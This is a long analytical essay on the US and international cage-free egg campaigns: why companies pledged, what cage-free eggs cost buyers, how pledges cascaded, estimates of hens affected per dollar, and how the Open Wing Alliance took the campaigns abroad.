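G includes the higher price of cage-free eggs and the staff time needed to find suppliers, rewrite contracts and track progress. A company may also worry that its competitors will keep buying cheaper eggs. Johnston adds that a company may fear activists will see it as an easy target once it gives in, and come back with more demands. Any goodwill the company earns from the announcement helps offset these drawbacks.

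The fear of further demands was reasonable. Less than a year after McDonald's pledged, Kowitt found groups pressing it to restrict antibiotics for pigs and cattle as well as chickens. Compassion in World Farming's head of US food business told her that the group would ultimately like to see hens on pasture. McDonald's chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, said, "There will always be people who want more."

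On this view, advocates can win by raising W or lowering G, and they did both. Videos and protests raised the cost of refusing. To lower the cost of agreeing, advocates ran annual sessions, each several days long, to help companies' food buyers write and carry out cage-free policies. Accepting a deadline ten years away lowered that cost further, as did an agreement among most of the major groups to concentrate on a single issue for the first time. Several groups had previously asked companies for different things, so satisfying one might have brought little relief from the others.

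### Why the plan was often enough

Bollard writes that "in many cases" companies committed to a cage-free policy after seeing the campaign plan, but he doesn't say how many. The rule suggests two reasons why companies would do this.

One explanation is that the plan made the threat more believable. Suppose giving in would cost a company $10 million, and a campaign would do $15 million of damage. If executives see an even chance that the group will go ahead, the expected cost of refusing is $7.5 million, so they should refuse. Then the group shows them a finished video and a schedule of protests. If they now put the chance at 90%, the expected cost rises to $13.5 million, so they should pledge. These figures are invented, but they show how a meeting could change a company's decision before the campaign had done any harm.

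The other reason is timing, since a company that gives in after three months has suffered three months of bad publicity and still has to buy the more expensive eggs. If it expects to lose eventually, it does best to concede before the campaign launches, when it can also present the policy as its own idea. Holding out makes sense for a company that expects the campaign to fail or wants a reputation for resisting pressure.

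The threat depended on the groups having the money and people to carry it out. The Open Philanthropy grants let the groups run bigger campaigns and more of them at once, so a company could no longer count on the activists being too busy with other targets.

The campaigns that became public mostly involved companies that had already turned down a private request. If many others conceded at the preview, the public campaigns probably make companies look more stubborn than most were.

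### Who negotiated and who applied the pressure?

HSUS did much of the negotiating, and The Humane League and Mercy for Animals did much of the public campaigning, but no group kept to one role. HSUS led the public campaign against Costco, while The Humane League talked privately with Compass and Walmart.

Having both kinds of group helped. An executive under public attack could call someone at HSUS who understood the business and was ready to thank the company for a solution. HSUS could avoid making accusations in its meetings because other groups were showing companies the risks of refusing. Aramark's experience fits this account. Shanker reports that Tod MacKenzie, its head of public affairs, had also worked with Balk on animal welfare at DineEquity, the owner of IHOP and Applebee's. Aramark therefore already had someone at HSUS to call when The Humane League campaigned against it in 2015.

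The Humane League further divided the work between paid staff and volunteers. *THL's David and Goliath Story*, an essay about the group's pressure campaigns, explains that staff choose the targets, do the research, create the marketing materials and negotiate with executives, but rely on volunteers for public outrage, which staff can't create by themselves. The essay describes the volunteers as surprisingly few and the time they gave as surprisingly little. If that is typical, companies were reacting less to the number of protesters than to the chance that customers and journalists would side with the protesters.

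It is harder to say how much each approach contributed. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a review of the research on corporate campaigns, notes that nobody has built a movement-wide database of which companies the groups approached, when and how they approached them, and when each company pledged. In 2018, the charity adviser Founders Pledge made the main attempt to establish cause and effect, relying on timing. Many large companies pledged soon after campaigns against them, some announced their policies jointly with advocates, and few pledged when nobody was campaigning. This is decent evidence that advocates mattered, but it can't separate the effect of a threat from that of a friendly meeting in the same month.

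### What did cage-free eggs cost a buyer?

The cost of giving in is the easier side of the rule to estimate, though estimates vary widely. Cage-free eggs cost American producers 19 cents more per dozen than caged eggs, according to *Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025). At that rate, the extra cost is about $2.1 million a year for a buyer of Taco Bell's size (130 million eggs, or 10.8 million dozen) and $32 million for one of McDonald's size (2 billion eggs, or 167 million dozen).

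But 19 cents is what producers paid in 2025, after ten years of building and running cage-free barns, not the price a buyer faced in 2015. Matthews and Sumner (2015) give the best estimate of production costs from around that time in *Effects of housing system on the costs of commercial egg production*. They compared three kinds of housing on one commercial farm over two flocks, as part of an industry-funded trial that McDonald's helped set up. A dozen eggs cost 67.0 cents to produce in battery cages, 75.6 cents in enriched cages and 91.3 cents in a cage-free aviary.

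The cost difference between the battery cages and the aviary was 24.3 cents. Buildings and equipment accounted for 10.4 cents of it, young hens for 7.3 cents and labour for 5.5 cents, while feed added only about a cent. Young hens cost more because they had to grow up in an aviary, and labour cost more because workers had to collect eggs laid on the floor.

This estimate comes from a single farm that was new to aviaries and lost 13.3% of its aviary hens, compared with 4.8% in battery cages. Herbruck's, the Michigan farm that supplied McDonald's, had been working on cage-free housing for 18 years and told Kowitt that it lost 5 to 7%. The estimate also depends on assuming that interest and depreciation total 10% a year. At 5%, which Matthews and Sumner also considered, the gap shrinks to about 19 cents. So the 2015 and 2025 estimates of production cost are closer than they look.

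Producers of a scarce product, however, can charge buyers more than it costs to produce. Few figures exist for what large buyers paid for cage-free eggs in 2015. The US Department of Agriculture launched a report on cage-free eggs, with wholesale prices, only in September 2016. The average contract price was then $1.86 a dozen, within a range of $1.35 to $2.40, according to Meat+Poultry. *McDonald’s move to cage-free eggs is a tipping point for the industry* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) reported that the national wholesale average for ordinary eggs was $1.78 in late September 2015, up about 82 cents in a year. The 2016 cage-free price was only 8 cents above that, but about 90 cents above the price of ordinary eggs in 2014, before bird flu. Neither comparison is good, because the prices come from different years, but they show how much the gap depends on the egg market at the time.

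USDA's *Feature Advertising by U.S. Supermarkets* (2017) gives average advertised prices for 2015 of $1.59 for a dozen ordinary large white eggs and $2.95 for a dozen cage-free ones. These prices include the supermarket's margin, so they overstate what a restaurant chain would have paid. A market comparison in SupplyChainBrain from a few years later put the premium at 81 cents. HSUS preferred a much lower figure of about a penny an egg, from a 2005 study.

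| Source of the estimate | Extra cost per dozen | Buyer of 130 million eggs a year | Buyer of 2 billion eggs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 study cited by HSUS | 12 cents | $1.3 million | $20 million |
| Producers' costs in 2025 (Bollard and Buckland) | 19 cents | $2.1 million | $32 million |
| Costs on one farm, published in 2015 (Matthews and Sumner) | 24.3 cents | $2.6 million | $40.5 million |
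| Later market prices (SupplyChainBrain) | 81 cents | $8.8 million | $135 million |
| Advertised supermarket prices in 2015 (USDA) | $1.36 | $14.7 million | $227 million |

The actual cost in 2015 was probably between the third and fourth rows. That is a lot of money, but eggs are a small part of what most restaurants buy. At 24.3 cents a dozen, the change would cost about 2 cents an egg, or less than $440 a year for each of Taco Bell's more than 6,000 American restaurants and less than $3,000 for each McDonald's in the United States and Canada. Johnston thinks the campaigns succeeded mainly because a food company could estimate the most that agreeing would cost it. He is right that the cost had a limit, but his estimate of a low-double-digit percentage increase on a single ingredient is too low for 2015, when cage-free eggs cost 36% more to produce on the farm that Matthews and Sumner studied.

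The extra cost recurs every year, whereas a campaign may last only months. A company that expected to buy caged eggs forever would lose money by taking on $2.6 million a year to avoid a single loss of $5 million. A pledge makes more sense for a company that expects laws or customers to force the change eventually, because it pays extra only for the years before it would have had to switch anyway. Long deadlines also keep the early costs low. If McDonald's converted a tenth of its American eggs each year, the extra cost at 24.3 cents would be about $4 million in the first year and would reach $40 million only in the tenth. According to the poultry industry site WATTAgNet, a McDonald's executive said the company would use the ten years to spread out the cost. A company that doubts it will ever have to keep its promise can also leave much of the cost out of its calculations.

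Grocers had a different problem, because they could pass the higher price on to shoppers but risked losing those shoppers to a store that still sold cheaper eggs. Faunalytics cites mixed evidence on how shoppers would react. In a survey of one large grocery chain's customers, 87% said they would support a pledge to sell only cage-free eggs, but in a study of shoppers, 55% would not pay anything extra for them. A grocer might reasonably give more weight to the second result. The prices supermarkets later charged for cage-free eggs had less to do with production cost, and they matter more to whether supermarkets kept their pledges than to why they made them.

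### Where the rule runs out

Johnston's rule works best for companies like Wendy's or Albertsons, which gave in under visible pressure. It fits McDonald's less well, because although the company had long faced lobbying, its managers were pushing for the change themselves. By Matthews and Sumner's figures, McDonald's could have moved to enriched cages for 8.6 cents a dozen, or about $14 million a year. It chose cage-free eggs, which cost about $26 million a year more, mainly because only they would earn it credit with customers. Subtracting the value of that credit from the cost of giving in would make the rule fit, but the rule would then no longer be mainly about campaigns, since a company might change its policy without being threatened.

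Managers' own values matter as well. Advocates looked for sympathetic people inside companies. They also filed what Bollard calls "laudatory" shareholder proposals, which thanked companies for earlier animal welfare policies and encouraged them to see themselves as caring about animals. These tactics do little to make refusal more expensive, but they make sense if some executives wanted to do the right thing and needed a reason they could defend to colleagues. Johnston accepts that people in companies act for reasons other than profit, but thinks the financial comparison explains most of the difference between companies that give in and those that don't. He describes this as speculation from experience, and no one has tested it statistically.

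The rule would be difficult to test, because nobody outside a company knows what it expects a campaign to cost, and the company may not know either. Aramark would not even say what its switch to cage-free eggs would cost, beyond calling the premium "hefty". Without a separate estimate of W, one can explain any pledge or refusal by assuming a value of W that fits the outcome. The rule is useful for thinking about campaign design, but it can't show after the fact that pressure caused a pledge.

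Egg prices offer a rough test of whether current prices drove the pledges. Bird flu had made caged eggs unusually expensive in 2015, but the retail price then halved, from $2.97 a dozen in September 2015 to $1.49 in June 2016, according to WATTAgNet's *Dramatic egg price shifts cloud cage-free choices*. In the USDA's figures, the average gap between advertised prices for caged and cage-free eggs widened from $1.36 in 2015 to $1.67 in 2016. Yet pledges sped up in 2016, and the largest grocers gave in, when pledges should have slowed if companies had gone by current prices alone. So either companies were looking past that year's prices, or the pressure on companies that refused had grown even faster than the price gap. Part of the reason is that the groups had more money by then. Each company that refused also stood out more, because fewer of its competitors were still refusing.

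## Why did each pledge make the next one easier to win?

More money was only part of the reason that pledges came faster in 2016. Earlier pledges also seem to have made later ones more likely, a pattern called a cascade. One company's pledge could affect the next company in at least five ways. Some made the consequences of refusing worse, and others made agreeing easier.

### What a pledge did to the companies that remained

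Refusing became more conspicuous as more companies pledged. In 2014 a restaurant chain that bought eggs from caged hens was doing what nearly every other chain did, but by early 2016 it had fallen behind. This effect is weak at the start of a campaign, when almost every company is refusing, and strongest near the end.

Each pledge also freed the people who had been working on it. According to Open Philanthropy's grant write-up, *The Humane League Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns*, the Humane League won two to four pledges a year while it had two part-time staff on corporate campaigns. It then put four full-time staff on the work and won about 35 in a year. If the two part-timers amounted to one full-time post, wins per person roughly tripled. The comparison is rough because many of the new wins were over smaller companies, but extra staff alone don't explain the increase. The group had about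 400 food companies on its list and had approached only a fraction of them. The cruise line Carnival pledged less than 24 hours after the group launched a campaign against it, which freed the team to move on to another company, whereas Costco occupied several groups for nearly half a year.

A record of wins made threats believable. The Humane League says it told the Mexican baking company Grupo Bimbo that a campaign would begin on December 5, 2015. On December 4 the company produced a timeline for going cage-free worldwide by 2025. The group gave the owner of Einstein Bagels, Caribou Coffee and Peet's a launch date of December 15, and the three brands announced their plans on December 14. After pledging, Sodexo asked the group how to avoid similar campaigns. A group seeking a grant will pick its best stories, but companies that pledge the day before a deadline are probably responding to it.

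Each pledge made agreeing less risky for the remaining companies, because one fewer rival could undercut them with cheaper eggs. This mattered most to grocers. Many companies chose 2025 as their deadline, so they could also expect to bear the cost at about the same time. But a pledge offers little reassurance to a company that expects its rival to break it.

Pledges also gave farmers a reason to build cage-free barns, which made later pledges easier to keep. The country had 23.6 million cage-free hens in September 2015, 37% more than a year earlier, and one industry analyst expected farmers to add room for another 19 million in 2016. But converting takes several years and costs $30 to $40 a hen, according to industry analysts cited in *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards* (Mendez and Peacock, 2023). Until the new barns open, each additional pledge can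 make the others harder to keep by adding another buyer for the same eggs, though long deadlines eased this problem.

### One demand, one sector at a time

One company's pledge can embarrass another company only if their pledges are comparable. Suppose one chain had promised larger cages, another outdoor access for some of its hens, and another an end to beak trimming. Each could have pointed to its own reform, and none would have looked like a laggard. Once most of the major advocacy groups asked for the same thing, every pledge counted towards the same total. Similarly, Open Philanthropy says companies found the joint standard that advocates later drew up for chicken meat easier to accept because it was the consensus. It also helped that the public readily understands what "cage-free" means and that it is fairly easy to check whether a barn contains cages, as Animal Charity Evaluators'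 *Better for Animals* (2025) notes.

By agreeing on one demand, campaigners also made it harder for companies to choose something cheaper. Bollard recalls that as late as March 2015, a coalition backed by McDonald's, General Mills and other food companies published a report that largely endorsed enriched cages. Open Philanthropy worried in early 2016 that if Walmart chose this weaker standard, other companies would see an opportunity to do the same.

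Sequential targeting means campaigning against companies one after another and using each success to press the next. Advocates did this within sectors because companies mostly compare themselves with competitors for the same customers. Wendy's executives had much more reason to care what McDonald's bought than what Sodexo bought. The campaigns also moved roughly from easier sectors to harder ones. The caterers had already switched most of their shell eggs to cage-free, and The Humane League prompted dozens of Sodexo's campus clients to ask it to go further. Grocers came last, and Bollard describes them as historically more obstinate than other food companies.

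The actual sequence was less orderly than this suggests. HSUS campaigned against Costco, a grocer, before McDonald's had pledged, and General Mills pledged before most other manufacturers. So the order partly reflects which companies happened to give in first.

### How a cascade starts and stops

The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied yes-or-no choices, such as whether to join a riot, where the benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others have joined. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person will.

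In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would probably describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as respectable people watching a lone troublemaker.

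More generally, let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share that has joined by step t. Everyone whose threshold has been reached joins at the next step, so r(t+1) = F(r(t)). Joining stops when F(r) = r, because the share that has joined doesn't reach anyone else's threshold.

Food companies were watching one another, and campaigners were also pressing them. In an invented example that combines the two influences, conceding would cost five firms 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and a campaign can put pressure on any of them by imposing a cost of 3. A firm pledges if the pressure on it is at least as large as its cost of conceding. Each pledge raises the pressure on the remaining firms by 1 and lowers their cost of conceding by 1. The campaigners start with the firm for which conceding costs least.

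| Firm's starting cost | Pressure rises and cost falls | Only pressure rises | Neither changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 against 2: pledges | 3 against 2: pledges | 3 against 2: pledges |
| 4 | 4 against 3: pledges | 4 against 4: pledges | 3 against 4: refuses |
| 6 | 5 against 4: pledges | 5 against 6: refuses | 3 against 6: refuses |
| 8 | 6 against 5: pledges | 5 against 8: refuses | 3 against 8: refuses |
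| 10 | 7 against 6: pledges | 5 against 10: refuses | 3 against 10: refuses |

If the pressure rises and the cost falls, the firms' thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the same pattern as in Granovetter's first crowd, and all five pledge. If only the pressure rises, the thresholds are 0, 1, 3, 5 and 7. No firm is willing to pledge third, so the pledges stop after two. They also stop after two if only the cost falls, and after one if neither changes.

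Starting with the firm that has the highest cost of conceding fails, because a pressure of 3 can't overcome a cost of 10. Suppose each public failure also makes the campaigners' next threat less frightening and lowers the pressure they can impose by 1. After one failure, they can impose a pressure of only 2, which is just enough to make all five firms concede if the campaigners now take them in the right order. After two failures, they can impose only 1, and even the firm with the lowest cost refuses.

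Real campaigners don't know these numbers. McDonald's had one of the largest egg bills in the country but pledged before most other chains because its managers expected to gain from the change. The easiest target is the company with the lowest cost after subtracting such gains, which may not be the one that buys the fewest eggs. Pledges also differ in how much they influence other companies. A bagel chain's pledge would have less influence than one from McDonald's, which Bollard calls "a critical domino".

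Granovetter also warned against inferring what individuals want from what a group ends up doing. The companies that pledged in 2016 may have cared no more about hens than they did in 2012.

### Do forced pledges spread?

In the threshold model, every earlier decision counts equally, but a study of another campaign suggests that it matters how each decision came about. In 2009 an American student group, United Students Against Sweatshops, pressed universities to stop doing business with Russell Athletic, a clothing maker that had closed a factory in Honduras after efforts to unionise its 1,300 workers. The company gave in after more than 75 major universities, many of which had never been targeted, pledged to cut ties unless it reopened the factory.

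Briscoe, Gupta and Anner (2015), in *Social Activism and Practice Diffusion*, found that a university that cut ties after disruptive protests had less influence on universities activists had not targeted than one that did so after evidence-based persuasion or with no activism at all. They argue that giving in to a sit-in reveals little about whether the policy is good. In *For activists disruption gains attention but education changes minds* (2016), they add that administrators elsewhere disliked seeing universities give in to intimidation. The campaign spread much further once the students brought workers from the closed factory to speak on campuses.

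This seems to count against the egg campaigns, which relied heavily on threats. But universities don't compete on sweatshirt prices the way grocers compete on egg prices. A food company that saw a rival under attack also had good reason to think it would be next, so fear could spread the policy without persuading anyone that it was right. The students also protested first and brought the workers later, so momentum may explain part of the difference.

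Still, the finding suggests that advocates were wise to issue joint press releases, praise companies in trade magazines and let them present their pledges as their own decisions. It may also help explain why McDonald's had so much influence. Its pledge looked like a business decision by a company that knew its customers, so other chains could learn more from it than from a pledge that looked like giving in to campaigners.

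### Would the later pledges have come anyway?

Bollard is confident that the pledges would not have happened without advocates. He also accepts that much or all of the later success may have been inevitable after the early pledges. Both can be true if advocates started a cascade that soon continued without them. In that case, much of the money they spent pressing American companies from 2016 on achieved little. Bollard resisted that conclusion in 2016, arguing that the Safeway campaign had set off several other grocers' pledges.

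Suppose the campaigners in the invented example stop partway through, so that their 3 points of pressure disappear and only the effects of earlier pledges remain. With the original numbers, no more companies pledge after that. If each pledge instead adds 1.5 to the pressure and takes 1.5 off the cost, the campaigners have to win only the first two pledges, and the other three companies follow without them. Whether the real campaign's later success was inevitable is disputed, and the answer depends on how strongly each pledge affected the remaining companies, which nobody has measured.

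Bollard's main evidence that advocates were needed is the lull after Burger King's pledge in 2012, when HSUS was busy with pigs and almost no other large food company followed. Founders Pledge's *Animal Welfare* (2018) relies on the same episode. The lull suggests that one pledge was not enough, but that is true in both versions of the example, so the lull doesn't show what would have happened without campaigns after about two dozen companies had pledged. Conditions had also changed since 2012, when HSUS and the egg industry were jointly promoting enriched cages.

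Bollard also checked advocates' accounts with senior executives at two companies that had pledged. Founders Pledge considers the overall case reliable, but it mostly summarises Open Philanthropy's evidence, so its agreement adds little independent support.

Egg farmers' plans are better evidence about early 2016. In the latest survey available to Open Philanthropy, producers of a third of American eggs planned to install new cages for about 3 million hens, along with cage-free housing for 4 million. Cages last for decades, so these farmers did not yet expect the whole market to change, and the big grocers probably did need pressure to pledge. A small restaurant chain that pledged a year later, after all 25 of the largest grocers had done so, may have needed very little pressure.

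### Laws, bird flu and shoppers

One rival explanation is California's Proposition 2. According to Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps people start charities, Animal Charity Evaluators has credited the law as the main reason the McDonald's campaign succeeded. But advocates had won that law too, so giving it credit means giving less to the corporate campaigns, but not to advocacy in general. The law also allowed cages if they were large enough, so it doesn't explain why companies promised to go cage-free across the country.

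Bird flu is a more independent explanation. Šimčikas (2019), in *Will companies meet their animal welfare commitments?*, points out that the outbreak made ordinary eggs so expensive that more shoppers bought cage-free ones. Retailers saw those sales jump just as advocates were asking them for pledges, and may have mistaken a temporary change for a lasting one. When ordinary eggs became cheap again, many shoppers switched back and some farmers shelved their plans for cage-free barns. Šimčikas criticises Open Philanthropy for leaving bird flu out of its explanation. His criticism is fair for 2015 but fits spring 2016 less well, because ordinary eggs were already much cheaper when the largest grocers pledged.

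Shoppers' changing tastes seem too weak to explain the run of pledges. In a survey that Charity Entrepreneurship cites, half of consumers would pay no more than 30 cents extra for a dozen cage-free eggs. Price made up 43% of the importance they gave to different features of eggs, and animal welfare 8%. Faunalytics' *Impact Of Corporate Commitments On Public Attitudes* did find that cage-free announcements drew a higher share of positive reactions than other articles, and that the most common complaint was how long the change would take. A company could therefore hope that a pledge would earn goodwill, but could not expect many customers to pay more for the eggs.

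Charity Entrepreneurship tried to separate these influences by estimating what share of American eggs would have been cage-free without corporate campaigns. In its model, past trends, prices and shoppers' willingness to pay explained a cage-free share of about 6% in 2017 and 2018, when the actual share was about 16%. It credited the campaigns with between 2.1 and 10 percentage points. The upper figure attributes to the campaigns everything the model could not explain, including any effect of California's law. The lower figure builds on a Founders Pledge estimate that The Humane League's campaigns brought each pledge forward by 1 to 1.5 years. For 2015, bird flu and the other factors explained nearly all of the cage-free share, but only if shoppers who gave up ordinary eggs all bought cage-free ones instead.

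Mendez and Peacock used better data to study the narrower question of whether pledges change how farms house hens. They followed 44 countries from 2006 to 2018 and allowed for housing laws, bird flu and lasting differences between countries. Each additional pledge in a country raised its share of cage-free hens by about 0.035 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.06. By that estimate, Canada's 16 new pledges in 2017 would have moved about 147,000 hens into cage-free housing. Bird flu had no meaningful effect on housing. They also tested whether new barns led companies to pledge, and found no sign of it. The study supports the idea that pledges make a difference for hens, but it doesn't measure how much campaigns or earlier pledges helped to win new ones.

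Bird flu and California's law probably explain some of the timing in 2015, but not why companies chose cage-free housing over enriched cages, which were cheaper and had the egg industry's support. Advocates had insisted on cage-free housing, and the companies' choice of it is the strongest reason to think advocates changed what companies pledged as well as when.

### How many hens per dollar?

In early 2016 Open Philanthropy estimated that each dollar spent on the campaigns had spared about 120 hens one year in a cage. At the end of March, Bollard put the figure at 250. He used the same spending and assumed the same five-year speed-up, but by then the pledges covered 125 million hens instead of 60 million. When pledges cascade, this calculation credits early spending with each new pledge, including those that other money helped to win.

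Saulius Šimčikas, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, made a much fuller estimate in 2019. He counted pledges about both laying hens and broilers (chickens raised for meat) in all countries from 2005 to 2018. His result was 9 to 120 chicken-years affected per dollar, a range Mendez and Peacock also cite. A chicken-year is one bird living for one year under the better conditions.

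He began with the 210 to 270 million hens in the United States and 100 to 300 million elsewhere that supplied companies with pledges. He subtracted those that would have been cage-free anyway, which left 240 to 390 million. He guessed that companies would keep their promises for 48% to 84% of these hens, and that the effect would last 4 to 36 years, averaging 15. He put the cost at $36 million to $84 million, including undercover investigations, research and overheads. As a rough check, the middle of each range and the 15-year average give about 52 hen-years per dollar (315 million hens × 0.66 × 15 years ÷ $60 million). His own calculation combined the full ranges and gave 12 to 160 for hens alone.

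Most of these inputs are Šimčikas's subjective 90% ranges, and how long the effect lasts is among the least certain. If state laws would soon have banned cages anyway, the pledges sped up the change by only a few years. He left out ballot measures, volunteers' time and the future cost of making companies keep their pledges. But even the worst end of every range gives 5.5 hen-years per dollar. That falls to about 1.25 if one also adds another $200 million for enforcement, the cost of legislative work, and the cost of the broiler campaigns, assuming those campaigns achieve nothing.

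Later judgements about new spending have mostly been more cautious. By 2024, Open Philanthropy thought the next dollar for farm animals would do about a fifth as much good as Šimčikas's average, which for hens would mean about 11 instead of 54. Šimčikas has since said he probably underestimated how long the effects last, and that he never checked his guesses about how many companies would follow through. Animal Charity Evaluators still cited his range in 2025, but warned that some such estimates are probably out of date.

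| Estimate | Spending counted | Hen-years per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, early 2016 | US corporate campaigns | 120 |
| The same, with Proposition 2 | Campaigns and ballot measure | About 20 |
| Bollard, March 2016 | US corporate campaigns | 250 |
| The same, with wider costs | Campaigns, first year of grants, ballot measure and investigations | 38 |
| Founders Pledge, 2018 | Donations to The Humane League, 2015–2018 | About 10 |
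| Šimčikas, 2019 | Cage-free work in all countries, 2005–2018 | 12 to 160 |
| Open Philanthropy's later discount | The next dollar | About 11 |

All of these figures can help a donor decide where to give, but they are not a full comparison of costs and benefits because they leave out what the change cost farmers and food companies. Open Philanthropy put the American egg industry's cost at $7 billion to $9.5 billion in 2019, and noted that fewer than 50 full-time advocates had pushed it to make the change.

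When pledges come in a cascade, average results per dollar are also a poor guide to what the next donation will achieve. A donation made before 2015 might have produced nothing visible for years and still helped to set off the pledges that followed. By late 2016, a donation could help win a pledge within days, but the company might soon have pledged anyway.

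## How did the campaigns spread to other countries?

McDonald's 2015 pledge covered only the United States and Canada, and many other American companies limited their promises to their home market. But Asia produces more than 60% of the world's eggs. From 2016 on, advocates repeated the campaign in one country after another and pressed multinationals to adopt the same standard everywhere.

### The first pledges abroad

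Open Philanthropy counted more than 800 pledges from companies outside the United States between 2015 and 2017, compared with just over 300 from American companies.

In September 2016 Aaron Ross of The Humane League met executives of Carrefour, one of the two largest retailers in France. He warned them that protesters in chicken costumes would turn up at its headquarters and shops unless Carrefour went cage-free. France had no major cage-free pledges at the time, according to Open Philanthropy's *How the Open Wing Alliance has Helped Free Hundreds of Millions* (2024). They did not agree on a deadline, but L214, a French group that already knew the company and could have run a large campaign there, helped keep the talks going. Carrefour pledged a few months later, and the other leading French retailers followed within months. This account comes from Ross and from a funder of both groups, but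 events followed much the same order among American grocers.

Danish supermarkets gave in about as quickly. The Danish group Anima won pledges from every major chain within months of receiving a grant, according to *10 Years of Change for Chickens* (Berlin, 2026), The Humane League's own history of the period. The German discounters Aldi Nord and Lidl and two British companies, Compass and the hotel group IHG, made global commitments. European campaigners had an easier job than the Americans, because the European Union had already banned battery cages and shops already sold plenty of cage-free eggs.

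Canada and Latin America had no such head start. The Canadian grocer Sobeys pledged in 2016 to sell only cage-free eggs by 2025, but more than 80% of its eggs still come from caged hens, according to Animal Justice's *Urge Sobeys to Go Cage-Free*. In Peru, where 98% of hens lived in cages, a group called ARBA, with two staff, had won more than 22 pledges by 2019.

### How the Open Wing Alliance works

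The Humane League founded the Open Wing Alliance at a meeting in Copenhagen in 2016. The coalition began with six groups. David Coman-Hidy recalls that animal groups in many regions were duplicating one another's work at best and fighting at worst.

Alexandria Beck, who then directed the alliance, explained its structure in a 2019 talk. The Humane League mostly recruits existing local groups, which already have volunteers and know the country, instead of opening its own branches. Members accept a shared goal of ending battery cages, a common strategy and some basic duties, but they choose their own tactics and can run other campaigns. Beck describes no formal rule for choosing a shared target. Members plan together at summits, and The Humane League's staff lead the negotiations with multinationals. Several members can also choose a regional target and ask the rest for help.

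In February 2017, seventeen organisations met in Warsaw and launched a campaign against General Mills, the first global target. The company adopted a global policy two weeks later.

The alliance also trains its members through courses and summits, keeps a library of more than 200 campaign resources, and has regional staff who advise local groups. Members can apply for grants of up to $100,000 a year, mainly to pay campaigners and people who negotiate with companies. According to its post on its 2026 grants, the alliance gave $1.94 million to 28 organisations in 24 countries that year. The average was about $69,000, which won't pay for many staff. Most of the money goes to new groups with few other funders.

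One of the grants went to Korea Animal Rights Advocates, which is new to cage-free work. More than 95% of South Korea's 53 million laying hens live in cages, so the group will begin by asking a large company to make 5 to 10% of its eggs cage-free. American advocates made similar requests of restaurant chains in the 2000s. In Ghana, about half of the hens have never been in cages, and advocates there aim to stop cages from spreading. Ghana's Animal Welfare League has won pledges from nine hotels, several of them after it published a ranking that ran from "Gold Standard" to "Dishonorable mention".

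Published figures for the alliance's size differ. Open Philanthropy reported 96 members covering 68 countries in mid-2025. In October 2025, The Humane League's *The Open Wing Alliance Releases Fair And Fowl 2025 Report* gave 84 organisations in over 72 countries, and Berlin's figure for August 2026 was "80+" groups in "70+" countries. Either some members left or the sources counted differently.

### What a global pledge adds

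A national pledge covers the eggs a company buys in one country, while a global pledge covers its eggs everywhere. Some companies reached a global policy in stages. Subway had promised to go cage-free in the Americas and Europe, so Asian groups asked it to do the same in their countries. Some groups negotiated with local managers and others campaigned. One campaign, in Thailand, had support from Malaysia. In 2019 Subway extended its policy to seven Asian countries, with a 2025 deadline.

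A global pledge is most useful to groups in countries where they could not have won one themselves. They can show the managers of a local branch what head office has promised and ask for a date and a figure, without having to persuade them that cages are wrong. The alliance therefore asks companies to translate their policies, and by 2019 six had published theirs in Chinese. In October 2026, more than fifty advocates met in Bangkok to press ten multinationals, including Marriott, Unilever and Sodexo, over their global pledges.

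National pledges also help campaigners win global ones, because a company that has gone cage-free in several countries can hardly argue that the change is impossible. Carrefour's French offices later helped a Turkish group win a pledge from CarrefourSA, and Carrefour's Taiwanese business became the first large retailer in Asia to pledge.

Global pledges also make the totals harder to interpret. *Global Cage-Free Markets* (Caputo and Sun, 2026) cites the Chicken Watch database, which listed 2,816 companies with cage-free pledges in 2025. The database's regional figures add up to 3,401, so Open Philanthropy's figure of "over 3,400 companies" probably counts some multinationals several times.

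### The campaign against Yum

Yum! Brands, which owns KFC, Pizza Hut and Taco Bell, had nearly 50,000 restaurants in more than 150 countries. Taco Bell had gone cage-free in North America, but the parent company had no global policy.

By June 2, 2021, a petition against Yum had more than 100,000 signatures, and The Humane League (2021) was giving supporters a phone number that connected them to a random Yum executive. The campaigners also sent a mobile billboard to the company's offices in Plano, Texas, and asked people to comment on Pizza Hut's Facebook posts. In New Zealand, Animals Aotearoa made the same demand of the local KFC, Pizza Hut and Taco Bell, and noted that nearly all the country's other food companies had already agreed to it. According to QSR Magazine, 77 organisations in 63 countries took part, with protests in places as far apart as Serbia and Nigeria.

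On August 26 Yum published a policy for the United States, Western Europe and other leading markets. A week later it extended the policy to the rest of the world. It promised to be cage-free in the major markets by 2026 and everywhere by 2030, and to report its progress every year. The Humane League said this was the largest and longest public cage-free campaign that advocates had won.

Hilton, by comparison, published a global policy 24 hours after the alliance launched a campaign against it in 2019. Yum may have held out longer because agreeing would cost it more. It would have to find cage-free eggs in many countries that produced very few. The 2030 deadline lowered that cost, much as ten-year deadlines had for American companies.

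### Hotels and manufacturers

Hotel chains made many of the global pledges. Hotel Business lists Marriott, Hilton, Accor, Wyndham, IHG and Hyatt among the chains whose pledges covered Asia. In 2020 City Lodge became the first African hotel chain to pledge, after more than two years of work with Humane Society International's African branch. Food manufacturers with global pledges included Unilever, Mondelez, Kraft Heinz and Grupo Bimbo.

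Some claims about these pledges deserve caution. Beck said that Best Western's pledge alone affected more than five million hens. That seems far too many for one hotel chain, since five million hens lay about 1.4 billion eggs a year, roughly two thirds of what McDonald's bought in the United States.

More recently, the alliance has turned to companies based in Asia. The Japanese restaurant group Toridoll gave in after a short campaign in 2022. Kewpie, a Japanese mayonnaise maker that buys 4 billion eggs a year, published a policy for its Asian markets in 2024. Berlin estimates that the policy spares 700,000 hens a year, but those hens would lay only about 200 million eggs, or 5% of what Kewpie buys. The alliance's campaign against the Korean food conglomerate CJ Group was still running in late November 2026, according to The Humane League's *Take Action for Animals*.

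### Where are the cage-free eggs?

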